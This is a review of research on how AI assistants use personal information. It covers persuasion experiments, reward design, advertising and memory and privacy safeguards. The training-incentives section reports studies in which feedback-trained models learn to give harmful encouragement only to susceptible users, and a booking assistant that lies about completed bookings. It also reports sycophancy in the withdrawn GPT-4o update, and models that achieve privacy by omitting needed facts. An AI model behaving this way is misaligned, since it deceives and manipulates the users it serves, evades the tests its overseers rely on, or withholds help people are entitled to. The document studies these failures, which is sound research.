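| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Short debate | Odds about 49% higher |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, some with nine more details | Conversation | 0.43 points |

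The user models in all four studies contained little information compared with the years of conversations an assistant can now draw on. Demographics hardly help an AI choose between an argument about clean air and one about cheap fares. A personality trait may help more, which would fit the contrast between the two single-message studies. But limited information can't explain why six demographic facts apparently helped GPT-4 in the debates more than a richer profile helped the models in the British study.

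The length of the replies might explain the difference. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of argument mattered more. A model that can make 25 claims in nine minutes can mention both clean air and cheap fares, so knowing which one matters to the listener helps less. A simpler explanation is that there were few debates and their result was partly luck.

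A model given no personal information also learns about its listener within a few turns, because someone who disagrees with a chatbot usually tells it why. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt their persuasion to an individual, gives two examples. One client mentions being a "lab tech", and the model separates metaphor from fact to suit a scientific mind. Another complains that protests block traffic, and the model switches from abstract principles to practical effects. In the British experiment, the simplest form of personalisation gave the model participants' opinions and reasons, which many would have volunteered anyway. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing about a person in advance, which may be much less than the total benefit of knowing about them.

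The studies also measured different outcomes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) separates perceived persuasiveness from changes in attitude, because a message can seem persuasive without changing anyone's mind. It describes experiments in which an agent's emotional language changed people's trust without consistently changing what they gave to charity.

Changing someone's mind may not change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a follow-up led by Hackenburg, found no correlation between a conversation's effects on attitudes and on actions. In its second study, the instructions that left people feeling they had learned the most also changed attitudes the most (a correlation of 0.85), but behaviour did not follow this pattern (−0.16). Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst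 way to get them to act. The British study's ranking therefore may not apply to purchases, petitions or votes. Knowledge of the person could matter more for these, because getting someone to act may depend on when they are tired or what they keep putting off.

In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot actively promoted it, compared with 22.4% when the products appeared in ordinary search results. Labelling the products and warning people in advance reduced the rate only to 55.5%. Telling the model to hide its persuasive intent reduced it more, to 40.7%. These conditions differed in how the chatbot promoted the products, so they don't show how much more persuasive it would be if it knew the shopper.

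### Longer relationships

The experiments closest to everyday use date from 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited American voters to use it. They asked people who already used an AI assistant to bring a document in which that assistant described their preferences. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For some, the chatbot began to argue quietly against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

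Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. When the results are expressed as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1 point, which could have been chance.

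The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The lack of opportunities can't explain the whole difference, because adjusting for the people who never heard the argument only doubled the estimate, to 0.068. The passages about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings heard the argument more often but were no more persuaded.

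Users in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Both effects would probably be larger if a company made its chatbot argue harder.

The experiment shows that familiarity and some personal background are not enough to make occasional hidden remarks very persuasive. It doesn't show what the background contributed, because Velez and colleagues gave every group the same kind of personalised chatbot. The chatbot also argued about only one policy, basic income. A system that searched a user's history for the worry most relevant to that policy, such as a redundancy, might be more persuasive.

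The five-day trial of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues varied what information the assistant had about participants, but the assistant wasn't trying to change anyone's opinion. On the last day, participants had to think of new uses for a household object with an AI's help, and some of its suggestions were impossible. People whose assistant had personalised its advice accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others did. Those whose assistant remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, by about half a suggestion. This result was exploratory and wasn't corrected for multiple comparisons, so it may not replicate.

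Memory may have a more indirect effect. The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster over time when the assistant remembered earlier conversations. If that result holds, an assistant with memory would gather more information about its users even if it were no more persuasive.

*Talk2AI* (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations on the same topic, such as climate change. It randomly assigned each person to one of four models, so the data can show how opinions change over repeated conversations, but not whether having more information about someone makes a model more persuasive.

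An assistant could also learn how to persuade someone without understanding them. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that records which strategies have worked on a persona over years of conversations, along with the persona's current trust and past concessions. In the tram example, such a system could try both arguments on a voter over a few months and keep the one that worked, without needing to infer that the voter cared about clean air. None of the four studies in the table gave its models this kind of record.

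### Persuading everyone and persuading one person

These results suggest that general persuasive ability and the ability to exploit personal knowledge can grow separately. A model with general ability produces arguments that work on most people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. A model better at exploiting personal knowledge would show a larger difference in persuasiveness with and without a person's details.

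So far, the evidence that AI is becoming more persuasive is mostly about general ability. The British study found a small gain from personalisation throughout, with no sign that it was much larger for the strongest models. The study used short profiles and models from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't rule out a larger gain for a newer model with a long user history. It does show that an assistant with no stored information about the user can be very persuasive.

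Developers have begun to test their models for harmful persuasion. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful persuasion to its safety rules in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" enough to be likely to cause additional severe harm. The framework also sets a lower alert level to warn the company before a model reaches the threshold. A model that reached it would need safeguards against misuse, and Google recommends protecting the model's parameters from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says that it may change substantially.

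Google obtained its results for Gemini 3 Pro with the methods of the harmful-manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues, described in the previous section. The results varied greatly by topic. In the investment task, people were more likely to change their choice after talking to the model than after reading cards that favoured the same option. In the health task, the model was less effective than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had, unless it was told to use manipulative tactics. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company therefore can't assume that a model safe in one setting will be safe in another.

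The study tested general persuasive ability, because it varied the model's instructions but not the information it had about participants. A model could stay below the threshold with strangers and still be much more persuasive with someone whose messages it had stored for two years.

Other tests also don't measure how much a user model would add to an AI's persuasiveness. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and hacking, as a capability that people could misuse. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety organisation, test whether models are willing to persuade, which matters because a persuasive model that refuses does no harm. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions such as joining a terrorist group,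 while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request.

### The missing experiment

No experiment described here gives stronger and weaker models the same people's real histories and measures how much each model gains. Such an experiment would recruit people who had used an assistant for at least a year and agreed to share their conversations. It would randomly assign them to an older or a newer model, and give that model either their own history or none. The result to look for is the difference between two gains:

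(newer model with history − newer model without) − (older model with history − older model without)

Suppose the older model moved people by 9 points without their history and 9.5 with it, while the newer one moved them by 11 and 14. The history would add 0.5 points for the older model and 3 for the newer one, and the difference of 2.5 would mean that the newer model made better use of it. If the newer model's figures were 11 and 11.5, it would still be more persuasive than the older one, but the history would add no more than it did for the older model.

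The researchers should add a group in which the model receives a stranger's history, to separate the effect of accurate information from the effect of telling a model to personalise. They should also measure both opinions and actions, and repeat the measurements after a month.

The experiment would need many people. With four equal groups, the difference between two gains has twice the standard error of a single gain measured in the same sample, so equal precision requires four times as many participants. Matching the precision of the British study would take over 300,000 conversations, although far fewer would be enough to detect an effect of several points. Using someone's private conversations to change their mind also raises ethical problems, which a harmless topic would reduce. An AI company already has the histories and both models, and could ask volunteers to let it try to persuade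 them that one of two charities should receive a donation.

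## How training goals and business models shape the use of a user model

Suppose an assistant has inferred that a user sleeps badly and worries about money, and she starts a conversation about her debts at one in the morning. An assistant trained to leave people better off the next day might help her list the bills and then suggest going to bed, while one trained to keep people talking might ask another question about the debts. Both replies draw on the same user model, and a more accurate model would make each reply more effective at achieving its goal.

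Developers set such goals through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, each reply receives a score called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score can come from paid raters, another AI model, or users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The company's business also affects which rewards the developers choose and which version of a model they release.

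### Why approval can reward telling users apart

In an invented example, an assistant advises people who are tempted to return to a harmful habit. Most want help resisting, but 2% are susceptible, meaning that they approve when the assistant tells them to give in. The table shows how often each group gives a thumbs-up.

| Strategy | Susceptible users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
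| Discourage everyone | 40% | 80% | 79.2% |
| Encourage everyone | 90% | 30% | 31.2% |
| Encourage only the susceptible | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

The last strategy earns the most approval, though only by one percentage point. Training can still teach the model this strategy because it adjusts the model reply by reply. Encouragement raises approval by 50 points in conversations with susceptible users, and the other conversations don't counteract this as long as the model can tell the two groups apart.

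Telling them apart takes skill at inference. Encouraging a susceptible user gains 50 points, and encouraging anybody else by mistake loses 50. So encouragement pays only when the probability *p* that this user is susceptible is high enough:

p > loss / (gain + loss) = 50 / (50 + 50) = 50%

The model starts from odds of 1 to 49, so the cues in the conversation need a combined likelihood ratio of more than 49. A model that can't read the cues well enough would get the most reward by discouraging everyone. A model with better inference, given the same reward, would get more by exploiting the 2%. Greater capability could therefore make a reward dangerous that had seemed safe. A long memory could do the same by supplying more cues.

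### Targeted manipulation in simulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn this strategy through training. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

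The researchers began with simulated users who all rewarded harmful behaviour, and the behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. A therapy chatbot encouraged users who said they wanted to commit violence, steal or use drugs. When its booking tool failed, a booking assistant told users that their tickets were booked or tried to talk them out of the trip. A third chatbot left out the drawbacks of risky actions that users were considering, and a fourth agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

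It isn't realistic for everyone in therapy to reward bad advice, so the researchers then made only some of the users susceptible. Each user came with a short background, which implied either that they depended on the chatbot and were easily convinced, if they were susceptible, or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It could also learn this when the backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible, so the cue in the background only has to correlate with a difference in ratings.

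Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language could not distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users from the original, because their questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the bad behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but it led the booking assistant to lie less and discourage trips more, which is harder to detect.

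The researchers designed the susceptible users to approve of harmful advice, so the experiment shows what training can do if such people exist. It does not measure how many there are or how strongly their ratings would affect a commercial model that also learns from many other signals. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

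Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2% result, with real or simulated users. As partial support, Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that training on human feedback could teach models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions. But the model had no information about individual raters, so it could learn only tricks that work on most people. Ratings from users are riskier in this respect because the user model describes the same person who gives the rating.

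### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. The company's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed.

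User approval served as a reward in the model's training, and it also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but its scores on OpenAI's tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

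However, approval training may not be the main source of ordinary flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. After pre-training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, then train it on preferences, which are choices between better and worse answers. Before the preference stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. The preference stage increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

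This is good evidence that removing approval from training would leave much of the flattery in place, but it is weaker evidence about targeting. The three models learned from fixed collections of preferences, whereas GPT-4o's update used ratings from ChatGPT's users. The tests also measured how often a model flattered people in general. A model could learn most of its flattery from example answers and still learn whom to flatter from live ratings.

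### Preferences that the system can change

Another problem with ratings is that the system can change what the user likes. Suppose a news app can show a user ordinary news or conspiracy theories on each of two days. At first she rates ordinary news 3 and conspiracy theories −2. But a day of conspiracy theories changes her tastes, and she rates them 10 on the second day. The better choice for the app depends on whether her original or changed tastes count.

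| Tastes used to score both days | Ordinary news | Conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes on the day | 3 + 3 = 6 | −2 + 10 = 8 |
| Her original tastes | 3 + 3 = 6 | −2 − 2 = −4 |
| Her tastes at the end | 3 + 3 = 6 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

An app that maximises the total of the daily ratings will choose to change the user, because the second day's rating more than makes up for a bad rating on the first. If it planned only one day ahead, it would show her ordinary news, which gets a rating of 3 that day instead of −2.

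The example simplifies one in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which analyses how a system should act when it can affect its users' preferences. The paper compares scoring by the tastes of the day with the way recommender systems learn from clicks. Scoring by the tastes at the end resembles common chatbot training, in which someone judges an answer after reading it, by which time the answer may have changed their mind.

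Using her original tastes works in this example, but serving a person's original preferences can also do harm. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage the patterns and make them harder to outgrow. Carroll and colleagues also describe a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even if it made him miserable.

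The numbers are also not enough to tell whether a change is bad. The same table could describe somebody who dreads her first swimming lesson and loves the second, and most people would want the assistant to encourage her. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could either reward undesirable influence or be too restrictive to be very useful. One of their own proposals allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing. With these numbers, that rule would block both the conspiracy theories and the swimming lessons.

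In its first statement about GPT-4o, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Using longer-term feedback would help reduce clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but loses readers' trust over time. But it also gives a system more time to benefit from changing its users, as the second day does in the news example. Longer-term feedback is therefore an improvement only if it measures something better than approval.

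### When better data helps customers and when it harms them

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) uses an economic model to address a related question about shopping platforms. A platform repeatedly offers a customer one of several products at a price. Each product is good or bad, and she learns which only by using it. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that they have features that hide their faults for a while, such as beautiful graphics and easy early wins in a game. The gloss eventually wears off, and she can then discover that the product is bad.

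The platform has data on similar customers, so it can tell which products will seem glossy to the customer, but not which of the others are good. She reasons correctly from her own experience, but doesn't realise that the platform can tell this, so she infers nothing from its choice of what to offer.

In a simple example, a platform sells four products. Two are good and worth $100 each to the customer. The other two, one glossy and one not, are bad and worth nothing to her. She can't tell the four apart, so she will pay up to $50 for any of them, and the platform charges $50.

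First suppose that the gloss never wears off. If the platform offers the glossy product, nothing goes wrong, and the customer gradually rules out having the plain bad one. That leaves two good products and the glossy one, so she thinks hers has a two-in-three chance of being good and becomes willing to pay about $67 for something worthless. With any of the other three products, there would be a one-in-three chance that she discovered it was bad and stopped buying it. The glossy product is therefore the platform's safest source of income.

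Now suppose the gloss wears off almost immediately. The glossy product is certain to disappoint her, while each of the other three has only a one-in-three chance of doing so, so the platform makes more by avoiding the glossy one. She then starts by paying $50 for a product worth about $67 on average, which means the platform's data benefits her as well.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove the general version of both results. Better data raises the platform's profits in both cases, but it raises customers' welfare when gloss is short-lived and lowers it when gloss is long-lived. They also find that when gloss lasts, a wider choice can make customers worse off if there are already enough products and they all look about equally promising. This is because the platform needs only one glossy product and is more likely to find one among many. If each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy,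 the chance of finding at least one is 44% among two products and 94% among ten.

These results come from a mathematical model and depend on its assumptions. If customers knew what the platform knew, they could treat any unexpected offer as a warning, and the platform might be unable to exploit its data at all. The model also has only one platform, so customers can't go elsewhere. But the role of time seems likely to carry over to AI assistants. A user usually discovers within minutes that an assistant's code is faulty, but may spend years sending a weak novel to publishers after an assistant praises it. On this reasoning, an assistant that earns money from approval is least trustworthy on the questions that take longest to settle, including many personal ones.

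An earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), lists cases that involve personal data more directly, such as companies estimating when people feel most vulnerable and showing them adverts for beauty products then.

### How training for helpfulness can damage privacy

A harmless-looking goal can also affect how a model uses personal information. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. They wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, and gave each one two equally useful answers. In one, the assistant asked permission before using information from places such as the user's email. In the other, it used whatever it judged relevant without asking.

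The second version contained no privacy violations, since an office assistant may reasonably look through its employer's email. The researchers then tested the models on different tasks, including a test with 493 situations in which the model had to choose whether to share personal details. Across six models, training on the second version reduced accuracy on this test by an average of 70.2% in relative terms, so a model that had been right 90% of the time would drop to about 27%. Training on the version that asked permission reduced accuracy by less than 1.5%.

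In the CIMemories benchmark, where models write messages using remembered facts, the average drop was much smaller, at 15%. The first test may exaggerate the damage because it makes the model choose from fixed options, and a modest shift in its preferences can change many answers.

The experiment also taught the behaviour fairly directly. Its examples trained models to use whatever they could access without asking, and the models kept doing so elsewhere. The results with ordinary training data are more surprising. Training on conversations in which one person comforts another reduced accuracy in the first test by 24.3% for GPT-4o mini and 20.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. Customer-service conversations reduced it by 17% to 19%, and computer code that printed its internal variables reduced it by 19% to 20%. School maths problems had almost no effect.

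After training on the emotional or customer-service data, the models did about as well on common-sense tests as before, and their scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2%. A company that ran only those tests would miss the problem. Removing the 10% of emotional conversations that seemed most damaging cut GPT-4o mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%, so part of the problem comes from a small share of the data.

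Goel and colleagues studied models from 2025 or earlier and did not test reinforcement learning. Their result still matters for the conflict between usefulness and privacy, because the two versions of the office assistant were equally useful, though one protected privacy less. The loss of privacy came from a habit that the training examples taught along with the tasks.

### Advertising based on chats

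OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and by August it had extended them to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan may see adverts, while the more expensive plans have none. The labelled adverts appear below the answer. At launch, OpenAI chose them by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and how the user had responded to earlier adverts.

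OpenAI's use of past chats to choose adverts may now depend on the user's permission. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI would ask people to opt in before it personalised their adverts. Until they opted in, it would use only the current topic, their rough location and their device type.

Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and not users' chats or memories. This protects users from one kind of exposure, but an advertiser doesn't need to know that somebody is impulsive if OpenAI's system can find the people most likely to buy. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several messages. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes an auction that weighs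 relevance as well as price. If relevance meant the chance of a click, a bid of $3 with a 4% chance would beat a bid of $5 with a 1% chance, so better predictions about users would be worth money. Advertisers can also ask the system to aim for purchases or other actions, which makes the system more like the platform in the economic model.

OpenAI says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps them away from subjects such as health and politics. Its *Ad policies* define "personal vulnerability" to include grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship, and its help page describes safeguards meant to keep adverts out of sensitive conversations. These safeguards require the system to recognise when a user is lonely or in debt. The company could use the same inference to protect that person or to target them with adverts.

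Separating answers from adverts matters because, in the shopping experiment described earlier, people chose sponsored products nearly three times as often when a chatbot promoted them as when they appeared in search results. A labelled advert under an answer looks more like the search results. But OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on a business's advert talk to an agent the business has paid for. These agents are much closer to the chatbot in the experiment, although the user chooses to start the conversation.

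Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose which posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect that December in most countries, and Meta promised not to use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics for advertising. Google said in December 2025 that there were no adverts in its Gemini app and that the company had no plans to add them, but it was already showing adverts alongside AI answers in its search engine.

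The pessimistic argument about incentives assumes that companies gain from influencing their users. That is now true of at least some assistants, though none of this evidence shows that a company has used chats to exploit anyone's weaknesses. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how people could trust answers from a model trained to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness alone, but outsiders can't easily check this.

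### Whether the market rewards serving users

A company may struggle to profit for long by mistreating its customers, because subscribers can cancel and an assistant known for manipulation would lose users to rivals. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update supports this argument. OpenAI acted within days, even though this was somewhat embarrassing and its early tests with users had looked good.

That update was easy to catch, however, because it obviously flattered many people, and reputation is a good safeguard against faults that people can see and compare. A model that behaved badly with only 2% of its users would attract far fewer complaints, and the other 98% would truthfully report that it had treated them well.

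Subscriptions remove the incentive to seek clicks and long conversations, because a subscriber usually pays the same whether or not she clicks on anything, and long conversations cost the company money. Tubefilter (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, making a similar case in 2024, when he called advertising a "last resort" that sets a company's interests against its users'. ChatGPT began showing adverts less than a year and a half later. OpenAI argues that the adverts pay for wider access. People on the free plan can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages, so the strongest protection from advertising goes to users who can afford a subscription.

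Subscriptions also don't remove the incentive to please. A company that depends on renewals wants customers to feel the assistant is worth paying for, which flattery may encourage. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship but more willing to use the model again. Recognising flattery may not be enough to resist it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, found that participants who noticed overt sycophancy still felt drawn to it.

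OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its advertising test had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This result can reassure people who worry that adverts are annoying or intrusive, but it doesn't show that the adverts were harmless, because one would expect the same result if they caused harm that users couldn't see.

Competition between AI companies serves users best when users can compare results. A programmer can give two assistants the same bug and keep the one that fixes it. Someone with a weak business plan will probably ask only one assistant about it, and if they ask two, they may prefer the one that praises it. Companies could then compete to make their assistants agreeable, and a company that made its assistant more honest while its rivals did not would lose customers.

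## Safeguards and what they cost in usefulness

Any safeguard that limits a user model risks making the assistant less useful. An assistant that kept nothing about its users couldn't bring up last year's diagnosis in an email to an employer, but it would also forget that someone takes warfarin. Some safeguards improve this trade-off, while others only make the assistant more cautious.

### Filtering memories

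A filter limits which memories reach the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried two filters on samples from PersistBench, their benchmark for the misuse of memories. One compared embeddings of each memory and the question, and passed on only the memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. The other used a separate model, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, to select the memories. The table gives failure rates averaged over five models.

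| Memories supplied | Leakage of irrelevant memories | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 88% | About 20% |
| Those at least 60% similar to the question | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Those another model chose | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |

With the 60% threshold, the models had hardly any memories left to misuse, so the result was much the same as switching memory off.

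Similarity is also a poor guide to relevance. In one PersistBench sample, a user who nearly drowned while scuba diving, and now fears deep water, asks for visually stunning documentaries about deep-sea exploration. Models warned the user about the phobia when they should have recommended films. A similarity filter could easily keep that memory, because the memory and the request are both about deep water. But a strict filter might drop the note about warfarin when someone asks what to take for a headache, because the question doesn't mention blood clots.

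Letting a model choose worked better. Leakage fell by more than a third, and failures to use helpful memories rose by only about 8 percentage points. A more capable model would probably choose even better, though the study tested only one model.

Neither filter works well against sycophancy, because the opinion that slants an answer is usually about the same subject as the question. A user's dislike of German Idealism is relevant to a question about Hegel, so a filter that selects relevant memories will tend to let it through.

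Pulipaka and colleagues think it is most effective to stop assistants from storing inappropriate memories or reusing them indiscriminately. By default, Claude does not store health information, so it also forgets allergies.

### Changing the instructions or the layout

Pulipaka and colleagues also left every memory in the prompt and changed the instructions. An instruction to personalise every response and an instruction to ignore memories unless strictly necessary pushed models towards opposite ends of the trade-off.

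GEPA, a program that improves prompts over many rounds, produced better instructions. In each round, a model reads some of the answers and the judge's criticisms, then rewrites the instructions to prevent the same mistakes. The final instructions were to use memories that bore directly on the question, ignore irrelevant ones and never treat a user's opinions as fact. They reduced misuse and suppressed fewer helpful memories than the restrictive instructions did.

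Most of that improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick remained highly sycophantic. Gemini 3 Pro was also a leading model, so the difference may come from how each company trained its models.

In PRISK, the benchmark for irrelevant details, missing options and sycophancy, Wang and colleagues had models first consider whether they needed the user's profile and past conversations to answer the question, and then write the answer. The table shows the average scores of the five models they tested this way, from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

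| Set-up | Leaving out irrelevant details | Including useful options | Resisting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 99.9 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| Profile and past conversations | 52.9 | 35.1 | 12.0 |
| The same, with reflection | 90.8 | 43.2 | 40.3 |

Reflection undid about four-fifths of the damage for irrelevant details, two-fifths for sycophancy and less than one-fifth for missing options. A user's police career is easy to recognize as irrelevant to GDP. But a user's age can seem relevant to a question about side jobs, so a model may still use it after reflection and leave out consulting.

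The more capable model didn't always gain more from reflection. Gemini 2.5 Pro ended with lower scores than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on all three measures.

The extra step also takes time and computing power. It is unknown whether it makes models ignore facts they need, such as a user's allergy, because none of PRISK's questions about irrelevant details required knowing the user's background.

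Changing the layout of the memories does less harm to usefulness. Assistants usually receive them as a single list, where a note about an illness may be next to one about a work deadline. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, had a model sort the same memories under headings such as health, finance and employment. They tested seven models on PersistBench. The best version let the sorting model add its own headings, such as "family", and reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2%. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. A filter with a 50% similarity threshold cut leakage further, to 24.4%, but raised those failures to 71.3%.

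Headings therefore seem to improve the trade-off a little. Dividing each heading into subheadings reduced leakage by only 4.2 points, so more detail isn't necessarily better. The samples contained at most 16 memories, and sorting may be harder with the hundreds that an assistant can accumulate, especially when a memory belongs under more than one heading. Filing an opinion under the right heading gives the model no guidance on whether to agree with it, and sycophancy fell only from 96.5% to about 95%.

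### Teaching models what to share

Safeguards for messages to other people have a related problem, because the assistant has to withhold some facts and still include what the recipient needs. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) reprints the CIMemories conclusion that privacy prompts lead models to share "everything or nothing".

Newer models do better than that. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 invented tasks, such as writing a message after reading someone's emails and files. A response was counted as clean if it neither leaked sensitive information nor omitted something the task needed. In the table, the result before each arrow is for an ordinary prompt, and the result after it is for a prompt that stressed privacy.

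| Model | Leaks | Omissions | Clean responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 14.5% | 18.3% → 17.5% | 63.2% → 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 22.8% | 10.8% → 16.5% | 57.9% → 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% → 30.3% | 36.1% → 32.6% | 37.3% → 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6% → 71.2% | 41.2% → 40.6% | 13.3% → 16.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% → 62.9% | 49.4% → 50.4% | 18.9% → 17.3% |

The privacy prompt increased clean responses by between 4 and 11 percentage points in all six commercial models tested, and helped the small open models much less. This is one of the clearer cases in which greater capability strengthens a safeguard, because an instruction to protect privacy works only if the model can tell what is private in that situation. However, Claude omitted more as it leaked less, so part of its improvement came from caution.

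The researchers kept only tasks on which models had leaked, so leaks are probably rarer in ordinary use. But the judges may have missed some subtle clues, and InferPriv found that a privacy prompt often leaves such clues in place.

A more detailed prompt can reduce leaks further. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which makes a model list each piece of information it is about to share, whom it concerns and who would receive it. The model decides whether to share each one and then writes the message. On PrivacyLens, a test of assistants that use tools, this reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33% to 8% without preventing it from completing its tasks. With two live tools, such as Gmail, OpenAI's o3 leaked 24.3% of the time when given a general privacy instruction and 6.7% with PrivacyChecker. With three tools, the rates were 28.6% and 16.7%, so the method was less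 effective in more complicated work.

Training can build this judgement into the model. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) used about 700 artificial examples, each with some facts that a task required and others that the model should withhold. The training rewarded the model for including the required facts and penalised it for revealing the others. According to Microsoft, this cut leakage on PrivacyLens by 17 to 19 percentage points in three of four small models and hardly changed their helpfulness. Mistral 7B's leakage, for example, fell from 47.9% to 31.1%. Prompting Mistral 7B to reason about privacy, without this training, lowered its leakage to 28.8% but made it much less helpful.

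The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked about 18% of the time both before and after training. It was the least helpful model at the start, so its leak rate may have been low because it did little.

The training worked less well when Tamber and colleagues repeated it with other small models. Qwen3-8B's leaks fell from 74.6% to 42.9%, but its omissions rose from 41.2% to 54.2%. The reward checked for particular pieces of text, and a model can avoid forbidden text by saying less.

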